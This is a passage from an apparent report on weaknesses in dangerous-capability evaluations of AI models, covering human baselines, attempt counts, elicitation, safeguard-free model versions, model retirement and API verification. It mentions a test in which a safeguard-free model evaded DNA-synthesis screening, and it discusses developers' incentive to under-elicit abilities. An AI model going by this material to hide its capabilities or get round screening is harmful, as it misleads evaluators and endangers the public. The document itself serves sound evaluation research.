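Human baselines also depend on pay and time limits. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents perform biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, paid biologists $200 for each task they finished, with a limit of five hours. Participants needed a relevant PhD or equivalent industry experience, and the organisers checked their CVs. The organisers also told participants not to use AI, and checked for violations by taking screenshots and comparing the answers with those of AI models. Without such checks, a human baseline could partly measure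 chatbot performance.

*TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well models choose AI research experiments, used an even stronger baseline. It recruited 24 experts, paid each for 4 to 16 hours of preparation, had at least two attempt each task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. If experts' scores follow a normal distribution, the better of two attempts averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. This baseline is a good way to show that a model can beat strong researchers. It would be too high for testing a dangerous ability, because a model could score below the best expert and still be better than most of them.

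Most benchmark papers outside safety don't describe their human participants this well. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. So safety reports aren't unusual in leaving out such details, but the omissions matter more when a company uses the comparison to judge whether a model is dangerous.

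The main faults affect a reader's view of the risk in different ways:

| Fault | Effect on the apparent risk |
| --- | --- |
| Participants lack relevant expertise, time or motivation | Too high |
| People take a harder version of the test than the model | Too high |
| The baseline is the best expert, when an average one would be dangerous enough | Too low |
| The only comparison is with earlier models | Can hide a high absolute level |
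| There is no comparison | Unknown |

A developer that wants its model to seem safe has no reason to choose a weak human baseline and some reason to omit human baselines altogether. In machine-learning papers, by contrast, a weak baseline helps the authors. But developers also have an opposing incentive, because they like to advertise that their models outperform experts. There is no evidence that Google left out the expert scores to make Gemini look safer.

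### When is it reasonable to leave people out?

STREAM allows a developer to omit a human baseline if it explains why. McCaslin and colleagues expect most good explanations to be that a baseline is infeasible because of cost, law or safety, or that it would not be informative. The developer must then offer another comparison and, for full credit, describe that comparison's main uncertainties.

When a public test's creators have already published expert scores, cost is not a convincing reason to leave out a human baseline. For a private test, the developer has to find its own participants. McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which 15 experts work for up to eight hours at $200 an hour, which would cost at most $24,000 before bonuses. A leading AI company can easily afford that, but finding 15 suitable specialists in the weeks before a release may be much harder. However,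 a developer can test people once and reuse their scores for later models, as long as the questions and format stay the same.

Hazard is a stronger reason to omit a human baseline. Some questions about weapons might teach the participants something dangerous, and McCaslin and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which export controls would require months of approvals. These concerns apply mainly to private questions about weapons and to trials with novices, and they are a poor reason to omit experts from a test of ordinary laboratory troubleshooting. For the most sensitive questions, a developer could recruit people who already do this work for a government, though they would be few and may not be typical of experts.

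Developers can also argue that retesting experts would add little because models already outscore them. Mythos 5.1, for example, scored 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test, far above the expert average. The old expert score is still worth printing because it shows readers how far ahead the model is. Anthropic prints it but refers readers to earlier reports for descriptions of its virology tests. STREAM requires everything to be in one document, so details of the experts would earn no credit if they appeared only in the earlier reports.

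The same report includes a stronger baseline for a harder test. In a task on modelling and designing RNA sequences, Anthropic compares the model with 57 people from what it calls the leading edge of the US job market in machine learning for biology. Its partner on the test, Dyno Therapeutics, had been collecting these results since 2018. However, Anthropic says it may skip trials with human participants for models that are not at the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. Skipping a trial is sensible if a similar model has recently had a good one, but repeated exemptions could lead to the ratcheting that McCaslin and colleagues describe.

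As models improve, the experts needed for a human baseline also become rarer. Anthropic already assumes that its recent models could significantly help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons. Its next threshold is whether a model could replace one of the few world-leading specialists needed to develop new ones. An average score for ordinary virologists is of little use in judging that, and there may be too few world-leading specialists to produce a reliable average of their own.

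Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was below this threshold, partly because of experts' ratings. The experts scored the model's help from 0 to 4, where 3 meant guidance comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and 4 meant insights comparable to a world-leading expert. These scores depend on each rater's idea of what a specialist or world-leading expert could do. Of the three chemistry experts, two gave the model a 3 and one gave it a 0.

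The company also reported an exercise in which five teams used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, which suggests that generalists can come close to specialists when both use the model. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but the exercise did not include a team working without it, which could have tested that belief.

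## Does the problem of unreported settings carry over?

Unreported settings are a problem in safety evaluations too, but there the likely error is to understate what a model can do, whereas in machine-learning papers it is to overstate how well a method works. Researchers who tune their own method heavily without reporting it make the method look better than it is. In a safety evaluation, a model can look safer than it is because the developer made only a weak attempt to draw out its dangerous abilities and didn't report that.

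### Same method, different results

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, with a numerical reward for doing well. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) used a reinforcement learning method called TRPO to train a simulated figure to run. They trained it ten times, changing only the random seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The averages differed significantly (p = 0.0016). A researcher comparing two methods this way could therefore mistake a difference caused by random seeds for an improvement in the method.

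Deliberate choices mattered too. PPO, another popular method, earned an average reward of 2,790 on a hopping task with a small network and 61 with a larger one. The choice of code had a similar effect. On the running task, TRPO earned 1,939 with its inventors' code and 205 with OpenAI's version, at nominally the same settings. OpenAI's version did slightly better than the original on the hopping task, so it wasn't simply broken.

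Henderson and colleagues also listed how many runs seven well-known papers had reported. Most averaged between three and nine runs, but two averaged only their best few. Averaging only the best runs makes a method look better and more reliable than it is.

### The expected best of n trials

Tuning works in a similar way to picking the best runs, because researchers try many settings and report the winner. Dodge, Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, worked out how much of a score to expect from the number of tries alone. Suppose that each trial uses randomly chosen settings and gives a score V on validation data, which researchers set aside for choosing between settings. The derivation has four steps:

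- One trial scores v or less with probability P(V ≤ v).
- The best of n trials is v or less only if all n are. For independent trials, the probability of that is P(V ≤ v)ⁿ.
- The best is exactly v with probability P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ.
- Multiplying each possible score by its probability and adding up gives the expected best score: E(best of n) = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ].

For example, suppose a method scores 60%, 70% or 80% equally often, depending on the settings. The expected best score is 70% after one trial, 74.4% after two and 79.8% after ten. Two papers could therefore report about 74% and 80% for the same method. A reader who sees only the two scores can't tell whether the higher one came from a better method or from more trials.

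Researchers can estimate the true probabilities from the trials they have already run, then plot expected score against budget without extra computing. When Dodge and colleagues drew such curves for two ways of classifying the sentiment of a sentence, logistic regression (a simple statistical method) had the higher expected score for budgets of fewer than ten trials, and a neural network had the higher score for larger budgets. Which method won a comparison could therefore depend on how many trials the researchers ran.

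Dodge and colleagues also estimated how much tuning had gone into some published scores. The creators of SciTail, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, had compared their new model with three others and concluded that theirs was best. Dodge and colleagues estimated that matching the published scores would take about two tuning trials for the simplest rival and 20 for the new model. With more tuning, all the models did substantially better than their published scores, and which model did best depended on the amount of tuning. These estimates depend on the ranges of settings that Dodge and colleagues chose to search, because the SciTail paper did not describe the original search.

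Papers usually don't report how they searched for their settings. In 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a large conference on language processing, 74% gave at least some of the winning settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the range of values searched. Readers of most of these papers could try to rerun the winning configuration, but they couldn't tell how much searching it took to find.

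Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the estimate is too low on average, because it can in effect count the same trial twice. If three trials scored 60%, 70% and 80%, the best of the three was 80%, but the formula gives an expected best of 76.7%. Tang and colleagues remove this bias by averaging the best score over every possible group of n different trials. In one of their simulations, the original estimate ranked the wrong network first when the budget was close to the number of trials run. The usual confidence intervals were also unreliable at large budgets. With 50 trials and a budget of 20, the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

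### From tuning to elicitation

Testers of a finished model don't choose a learning rate, but they make many similar choices:

| Training a model | Testing a finished model |
| --- | --- |
| Learning rate and similar settings | Prompt and temperature |
| Design of the network | Scaffold and tools |
| Length of training | Reasoning effort and token limit |
| Random seed | Randomness in each attempt |
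| Keeping the best of several runs | Counting the best of several attempts |
| Number of settings tried | Number of prompts and scaffolds tried |

A token limit caps how much text the model can produce, including its reasoning. Fine-tuning has no separate row because it is a form of training, with its own learning rate and seed.

Testers can put extra effort into a test in two ways, and a report should state both. They can give the model several attempts at each task, or search for a better prompt or scaffold before the final test. Allowing several attempts is realistic if an attacker could also keep trying. A search can find a better configuration or one that only scored well by luck. Suppose the score from one run of a 100-question test typically varies by four points through chance. If a team tries 20 equally good prompts once each and reports the best result, it will overstate the model's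 ability by seven or eight points on average, an error that at least leans towards caution in a safety test.

The effects of several weak settings can also compound. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) illustrate this with nine aspects of a test, such as tools, scaffold and reasoning. If each aspect keeps 95% of the model's ability, and the losses multiply, the test shows only 63% of it. At 90% each, it shows 39%. They acknowledge that the losses are not independent, since extra reasoning can partly make up for a poor scaffold.

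### One attempt or ten?

The number of attempts is the easiest setting to analyse, because Dodge's formula becomes simple when a task can only fail (0) or succeed (1). If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected best of n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is the probability of at least one success. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) uses the same quantity, called pass@k, to score programming ability, where k is the number of attempts.

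Take a model that solves every task in a test on 10% of its attempts:

| Attempts at each task | Expected score |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 12 | 72% |
| 30 | 96% |

If the developer has set a warning line at 50%, the same model scores far below it with one attempt and well above it with ten.

Real reports differ by this much. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what seven developers had disclosed by July 2025. Anthropic reported hacking challenges with 30 attempts and OpenAI with 12, so the model in the table would have scored 96% in Anthropic's report and 72% in OpenAI's. The institute found no mention of repeated attempts or tools in the reports of Google DeepMind or Meta, and found no tests to describe at the other three companies.

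The conversion from one attempt to ten is this simple only if all the tasks are equally hard. A model that always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest also averages 10%, and it would still score 10% after a hundred attempts. With ten attempts, an average of 10% could become anything from 10% to 65%, and only the developer's task-by-task results would show which. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the formula also requires independent attempts. Trying again doesn't help if the same broken tool ruins every attempt, and it may help more than the formula predicts if the model can learn from its earlier failures.

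Whether to count the best attempt depends on the threat. A hacker can usually see whether an attack has worked and try again if it hasn't. Someone with ten different answers to a virology question may have no way to tell which one is right without doing the experiment, so a best-of-ten score would overstate the help they get.

OpenAI used another method, consensus@32, for multiple-choice questions on biological risk. It scored the most common of 32 answers to each question. This can raise or lower scores, because it favors the answer the model gives most often. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, the majority of 32 answers would be right about 87% of the time, with ties broken at random. If the model were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right about 13% of the time. Readers would need to know that a score came from a majority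 vote to compare it with an ordinary average.

### The Virology Capabilities Test in two formats

The answer format can affect whether a newer model appears to have improved. Reed and colleagues point out that OpenAI's report on o3 used the single-answer version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which showed no progress because o1 and o3 both scored 59%. The format recommended by SecureBio, which created the test, requires models to identify every correct answer. When SecureBio later tested both models this way, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

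The recommended format is much harder. Each question has four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects exactly the right ones, so a random guesser would succeed at best about one time in 16. The format also magnifies small differences in ability. If every question had five statements and a model judged each one independently, it would need to judge about 81% of statements correctly to score 35%, and about 85% to score 44%.

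Reed and colleagues suggest that 59% may be close to the highest score that the easier format allows. That would be a low maximum for a multiple-choice test, and chance may partly explain the result. With about 300 questions, the difference between two scores near 59% has a standard error of roughly four points, so a real improvement of up to eight points could have gone unnoticed. A gap of nine points is harder to explain by chance. The slight differences in the questions may also have contributed.

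OpenAI disclosed its choice, stating in its report that the questions had single answers. SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards. OpenAI also clearly explained that it had changed the format of ProtocolQA, another test in the same report. But readers of the virology result could easily have missed how much the format mattered, because nobody had yet published the other pair of scores.

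The name still covers several tests:

| Source | Questions | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's report on o3 | An early version | One choice |
| SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* | 322, of which 221 have images | All the correct statements |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 107 without images, from a version with 279 | All the correct statements |

The Beam report warns readers not to treat its result as a score on the complete benchmark. It also gives experts' average score on the same text-only questions, 21.1%, so the model and its baseline were at least scored on the same subset.

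### How far do scaffolds and safeguards move a score?

Epoch AI's comparisons on programming tasks, described earlier, found that changing the scaffold could change a model's score by 11% to 15%. ARC Prize reported a much larger effect for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well AI systems handle unfamiliar environments, but 99% when a new adapter connected it to the test. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post that quotes these results, argues that such a score measures the complete system and not the model alone. Measuring a complete system is reasonable in a safety test, since attackers would use one too, but it is hard to know whether theirs would resemble the system that scored 63% or the one that scored 99%.

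ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test a dangerous ability, and evidence from biology is more mixed. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers tests of an OpenAI model from June 2026, some of them run with Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for coding agents. On World-Class Bio, which tests knowledge that only a few specialists have, the model scored about 68% with and without Codex. This makes sense, because tools for writing and running code add little to recalling an obscure fact.

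Removing the safeguards greatly changed the results of another SecureBio test, in which the model had to design genetic sequences that would get past the screening used by companies that sell DNA. A special version of GPT-5.6 Sol, without outside filters or a trained tendency to refuse, found a known but inconvenient way to do this in the large majority of attempts. The version meant for release refused the task outright. The first result indicates what the model could do for someone who got around its safeguards, while an ordinary user would get the refusal. A report that gave only the refusal would tell readers almost nothing about the model's underlying ability, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that some reports have tested only models with safeguards.

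Some published comparisons don't separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold. LatchBio ran 111 biosecurity tests on 22 model-scaffold pairs. Scores ranged from 25.4% (GPT-5.6 Luna with the PI scaffold) to 50.3% (Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code). These two pairs differ in both model and scaffold, so the 25-point gap doesn't measure the effect of either alone. LatchBio also excluded refusals from the calculation, which gives higher scores than counting them as failures.

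Gringras and Salahshoor cite 2024 work by METR in which elicitation mattered much more than model version on certain agent tasks. Their own worked example, based on a programming test, assigns a separate loss to each of several weak settings. But for four of these, including the scaffold and tools, the model changed along with the setting, so the figures overstate or understate the setting's effect by an unknown amount. A convincing experiment would hold the model and tasks fixed, change one setting at a time and count refusals the same way throughout.

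### Who gains from trying harder?

Machine-learning researchers benefit from tuning their own method for as long as they can, but a developer that must show its model is below a capability threshold gains nothing from strong elicitation. Each extra week of elicitation costs money, may delay the release, and can only raise the best score found, perhaps past the threshold.

Some companies in other industries have cheated on tests where a low reading was the good result. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars. This shows where the incentive can lead, but it is not evidence about how any AI developer behaves. A vague description of elicitation isn't evidence of weak elicitation either, because the developer might have tried very hard and kept the details private.

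Developers do publish findings that work against their immediate interests. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it had tested a forthcoming model, Astra, and could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability. It then released GPT-6 Astra as its first model at that level (OpenAI, 2026). A company determined to stay below its thresholds could have tested less thoroughly and reported less.

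The incentive also weakens once a developer accepts that its model has crossed a threshold, because further elicitation can no longer change that decision. OpenAI treated its August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and applied the matching safeguards. Adding five points to a biology score with a better prompt would hardly matter for that classification. Better prompting matters more for AI self-improvement, where the company concluded that neither model had reached "High", and for any higher threshold that a model is approaching.

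Testers can also fail to draw out a model's full abilities when they have no motive to understate them. Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 academic papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. The typical paper tested a model well behind the best one available at the time. Of the papers on reasoning models whose full text they could check, only 21.2% stated whether reasoning was switched on. Most of these researchers had no reason to keep a model's score below a capability threshold. Cost, limited access and slow publishing could explain the pattern, but the study did not test these explanations.

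Independent testers have less reason than developers to want a low score, but they may know less about how to get the best out of a model. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it a guide to setting up the Codex scaffold, along with access to a version without safeguards and to the model's unedited reasoning. SecureBio also got suggestions from OpenAI but kept control of its methods. This is probably better than leaving outsiders to find a good scaffold by themselves in a week or two, but it makes their results depend partly on the quality of the developer's advice. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post before publication.

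### How much effort is enough?

No tester can try every prompt and scaffold, so a developer needs some principle for deciding when to stop. One is to match what a plausible attacker could do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies' safety policies partly on whether the companies justify their elicitation this way. It gave 75% to a policy in which the company promised to scale elicitation to the resources of the relevant attackers, and listed fine-tuning, tools, better prompts and several models working together as possible techniques. The policy lost marks because the company didn't explain what resources it assumed attackers had, or how much computing power it would use for fine-tuning.

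Those assumptions can decide the result. If a model succeeds at an attack on 1% of attempts, a tester who tries ten times has a 90% chance of seeing only failures. An attacker who can make 300 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. Testers can sometimes estimate the results of more attempts from the ones they made, but only roughly. After 30 failures in a row, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 9.5%, and at that rate an attacker would probably succeed within eight attempts. Dodge and colleagues make no claim about budgets larger than the one researchers used, and safety testers should be equally cautious about extrapolating.

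In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison, Anthropic and OpenAI had both tested versions of their models without safeguards, but neither mentioned fine-tuning a model for the specific dangerous task. If customers can reach a model only through the developer's servers, the developer may be able to prevent attackers from fine-tuning it. But anyone who can download a model can train it further, so a test without fine-tuning is much weaker evidence that a downloadable model is safe.

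Not every test should use maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI uses the lowest reasoning setting it offers when it measures how its models respond to requests for disallowed content and to conversations about mental health, because most people use the models at that setting. This is sensible for estimating how often ordinary users will get a bad answer, but it would be a poor way to rule out a dangerous ability, since an attacker can choose a higher setting.

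### What reports disclose about runs and uncertainty

None of the three 2025 reports that Reed and colleagues audited described elicitation in full, so a low score in any of them could have several explanations. McCaslin and colleagues observe that the model may lack the ability, the testers may have failed to draw it out, or safeguards may have blocked it without anyone checking how easily a user could bypass them. For sensitive prompts or methods, Reed and colleagues recommend the kind of independent confirmation that STREAM allows.

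Some third-party testers now provide much more detail. In its April 2026 report on GPT-5.5, SecureBio stated the reasoning level for its question-and-answer tests, the scaffold for one of its agent tests, the number of runs (usually at least ten) and the share of questions the model refused. It also gave an error margin for each main score. For its agent test ABC-Bench, it reported results both with refusals counted as zero and with refusals left out.

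Readers could easily misunderstand the reported error margins. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% ± 0.3% on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test has 322 questions, so the standard error from the choice of questions alone is about 2.8 points, and the reported margin can only cover differences between repeated runs. It doesn't show how the model would do on other virology questions or with another prompt.

Such a margin may cover little of the variation in a model's reported scores, as GPT-5.5's results on World-Class Bio show. The April report gives 53.2% ± 0.6% for a pre-release version. In June, SecureBio put the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies roughly 59% for the older model. The six-point difference is about ten times the printed margin. A later version of the model, a different scaffold or fewer refusals could each explain it.

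How evaluators handle the results of a test can matter as much as the settings they chose beforehand. METR warned that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks depended heavily on its choices in handling the results. A second team with the same model, tasks and scaffold could therefore reach a different figure unless it knew those choices. Standard lists of settings concentrate on prompts and sampling, so they would not include them.

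Developers could solve much of the problem with attempts, without running more of them, by publishing a curve that shows the chance of success for each number of attempts instead of a single score. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* estimates the chance of at least one success in k attempts as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where n is the number of attempts made, c is the number of successes, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If a model succeeds in three of 30 attempts at a task, this formula gives 10% for one attempt and 72% for ten. Putting the observed 10% into the simpler formula would give only 65% for ten attempts. The simpler formula's estimates are too low on average, for the same reason that Dodge's estimate was.

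A company with a threshold at 50% could average these estimates over all its tasks and report where the curve crosses that threshold. Readers could then pick the number of attempts they think an attacker would make. Prompts and scaffolds may be worth keeping secret, but knowing the number of attempts would be of little use to an attacker.

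## What changes when the model is closed and reached through an API?

Most leading models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on its own servers. Outsiders send requests and get text back through an API, an interface that lets one program use another over the internet. A second team could have every question, prompt and script from the original test and still fail to repeat the result, because it can't be sure it is testing the same model.

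### Versions that the public never gets

To find out what a model could do for someone who got around its safeguards, a developer needs a version that doesn't refuse. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) calls this the pre-mitigation model, and the version with safeguards the post-mitigation model. If a developer trains a model to be useful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time, there is no finished version without safeguards until the developer builds a "helpful-only" one for the test.

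Bowen and colleagues argue that companies should report results for both versions, because either result alone can mislead. A model that lacks dangerous abilities and refuses dangerous requests is probably safe to release in any form. A model that lacks the abilities but complies with the requests may be safe for now, but its developer needs better safeguards before releasing a more capable one. A model that has the abilities but reliably refuses may be safe behind an API but not as a download. A model that has the abilities and complies needs stronger safeguards before any release.

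*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a summary of a paper, describes a test of four models. Multiple-choice chemistry questions measured each model's knowledge, and the questions were then rewritten as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

| Model | Score on chemistry questions | Dangerous requests it complied with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
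| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 would look equally risky from the first column alone, and o1 would look much like Gemini 1.5 Pro from the second alone. Bowen and colleagues could not get versions of the models without safeguards, so they had to choose questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. Their knowledge scores are therefore a rough substitute for the test they want companies to report.

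When Bowen and colleagues surveyed AI companies in early 2025, few had reported results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so for o1. Google's Gemini 1.5 report covered only the version with safeguards, while Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude but did not state how often they still refused. Outside testers mostly had access only to the released versions. Some have since been given more access, including METR and SecureBio for GPT-5.6 Sol.

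Reporting results both with and without safeguards makes a model report easier to interpret, but outsiders can repeat only the test with safeguards. The result without safeguards usually matters more for deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold, and the developer would have to release that version of the model to let everyone check it.

A developer may also have tested an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before training finished. Such a difference is one possible explanation for the gap, described earlier, between SecureBio's two scores for GPT-5.5 on World-Class Bio.

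The released product can also contain hidden parts. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) lists web search, filters, stored information about the user and a system prompt, meaning instructions that the company places before the user's own. Language models are very sensitive to small changes in prompts, and most companies do not publish the system prompts of their chat products. Anthropic is one of the few to publish any part of its own. An outsider who gets a different score from such a product can't tell whether the difference comes from the model or from another part of the product.

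### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

A model can also change after its release. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same tasks. In the first version of the study, GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of 500 prime numbers as prime in March but only 2.4% in June, as Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

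The test was seriously flawed because "yes" was always the right answer. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a newsletter post from AI as Normal Technology, describes a second test with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version called nearly all of these prime as well, and the June version called nearly everything composite. GPT-4's usual guess had changed, and neither version seemed able to test whether a number was prime.

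Chen and colleagues later revised the study to include 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's March score can be reconciled with the newsletter's finding because the two sets of composites were different. The newsletter had used only products of two primes, with no factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which are divisible by 2 or 5. Someone who called every number prime unless it was even or ended in 5 would also score about 84%. GPT-4 may not have used this rule, but its score is weak evidence that it could do the mathematics.

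Another reported decline had a similar problem. Chen and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's code ran without edits, and the June version's code failed more often. According to AI as Normal Technology, the newer version had started adding text around the code, and nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct.

The newsletter therefore distinguishes capability, which a model gets mainly from its long initial training, from behaviour, which later and cheaper training can easily alter. GPT-4's behaviour did change. When Chen and colleagues asked it to reason step by step about primes, its average answer fell from 638 characters in March to four in June. A second team using a prompt that had worked in March would have got a lower score in June, even if a different prompt could have restored the old score. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, such a change could make a model look safer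 even though an attacker could still get as much from it.

OpenAI offered both versions under separate dated names, so the study didn't catch the company secretly changing a model. A researcher who had recorded the dated name could have returned to the March version for as long as OpenAI kept it. Michaelov and colleagues note that the two GPT-3.5 versions are no longer available. But Chen and colleagues published their prompts and the models' answers, so anyone can still check the scoring.

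### Models that disappear or redirect

In March 2023, OpenAI announced on a Monday that it would withdraw Codex, a 2021 model for writing code, by that Thursday (the coding agent now called Codex is a different product). AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counts 96 computer-science papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts. The post also refers to "hundreds" of papers that nobody could reproduce any more. That is possible, since a search of abstracts misses many papers, but the count doesn't establish it. After complaints, OpenAI let researchers apply for access for a limited time.

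Companies now give longer notice. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models in *Model deprecations*, and it is giving exactly 60 for Claude Opus 4.5, which is due to retire on 22 January 2027. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may withdraw previews after about two weeks' notice. It gave only three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, announcing in October 2026 that they would shut down in January 2027. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the announcement gives no such reason for these models.

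Six months is enough time for a business to switch models, but short for research. An outsider has to read the model report, obtain funding, build the test and run it, and may then want to answer objections with another run. The three models whose reports Reed and colleagues audited came out in spring 2025, and this was their status in early December 2026:

| Model | Availability through the developer's API |
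| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | Retired on 15 June 2026 |
| o3 | Due to shut down on 11 December 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Limited since September 2026 to people who had already used Gemini 2.5 models |

A new team could therefore no longer run Claude Opus 4 and would have less than a week to test o3. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity to customers who want to keep using a retired model, but few academic groups could rely on that.

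When a script requests a retired model from Anthropic's API, it gets an error message, so the failure is visible. Google has instead redirected some requests to another model. On 8 October 2026, it began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, released eight weeks earlier, to Gemini 3.8 Flash. An old evaluation script would still produce a score, and a researcher who hadn't read the announcement might publish that score under the wrong model's name.

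A dated model name doesn't always keep referring to the same model. In May 2025 the software developer Simon Willison quoted a Google announcement that the preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro dated 25 March now pointed to the one dated 6 May. Researchers should therefore record the date of every run, the model name they requested and any model name that the API returns. Michaelov and colleagues point out that a date can at least show readers when a model may no longer behave the same way.

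Retirement does not have to be permanent. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly inside the company, for as long as the company exists. It acknowledges that researchers lose access when it retires a model, and hopes to make old models available again at some point. Saved weights would solve much of the problem, but repeating an evaluation faithfully could also require the old system prompt, filters and software. The commitment might not cover a helpful-only version that existed just for testing.

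### Is the API running the right model?

Several companies may offer a model under the same name but run it differently. Many quantize the weights, which means storing them with less numerical precision, to save money. Others might add a hidden watermark to the generated text or make a mistake in the sampling settings. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test that can detect such differences from the generated text alone.

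The tester sends the same prompts many times to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, called the reference. The test then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same character or token (a word or piece of a word). If S is the average number of matches for a pair, the distance between the two sources is

D = S(reference, reference) + S(API, API) − 2 × S(reference, API).

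Suppose two reference answers match in 20 of 50 positions on average, two API answers also match in 20, and a mixed pair (one reference answer and one API answer) matches in 14. Then D = 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12. If both sets of answers came from the same model, mixed pairs would match as often as the others, and D would be close to zero.

Some distance will appear by chance, so the tester also draws many pairs of samples from the reference alone and calculates D for each. If the API's distance is larger than 95% of these, the tester concludes that the two sources differ, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

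In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected quantization or watermarking with a median probability of 77.4%. It nearly always detected when a model had been replaced by an unrelated one, but was less reliable when the two models came from the same family. It was also much worse at detecting a mild reduction in precision, from 32 bits per number to 16.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 versions of four Llama models that nine companies were selling in summer 2024. Meta publishes these models' weights, so the team could run its own reference copies. It accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit precision as correct and used a stricter 1% false-alarm rate. Even so, 11 of the 31 differed from Meta's weights. All four of Perplexity's versions failed, and one was about as far from the real Llama 3 8B as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

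A failed test doesn't show why the outputs differ, or that the API's answers are worse. On a programming benchmark, the distance between two sources was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy. Passing isn't proof of a match either. Together AI passed every test although it had disclosed that it used quantization, so either the versions tested were not quantized or the test missed it. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, as the paper discloses.)

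*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the same test to "shadow" APIs, which claim to offer access to well-known commercial models. At one provider, the models sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both gave outputs that differed significantly from those of the official models on mathematics and science questions. The paper also warns that a pass covers only the samples tested. A provider could serve the real model for some requests and a cheaper one for others.

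Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model. They can still use the test to find out whether an API's answers have changed since an earlier date, or whether a reseller's answers match the developer's. They can't use it to check whether the developer's API serves the version described in the model report, unless the developer supplies reference answers. A developer could publish a few hundred answers to harmless prompts with each report, generated by the version it tested. Checking the API against those answers later would be cheap, since the audits by Gao and colleagues cost less than a dollar each.

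### Why the same request can get different answers

An unchanged model can still answer the same request differently. Because of how computers round numbers, this often happens even at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the token with the highest score and should in theory give the same answer every time.

A computer keeps only a limited number of digits after each calculation, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Suppose it keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, then adds the second 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A language model computes the scores for possible next tokens with a very large number of additions, though with much more precision than in this example.

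Companies process customers' requests in batches because this is much cheaper than handling them one at a time. To save time, the software may split up the additions differently for different batch sizes, so the last digits of a token's score can depend on how many other people are using the service at the time.

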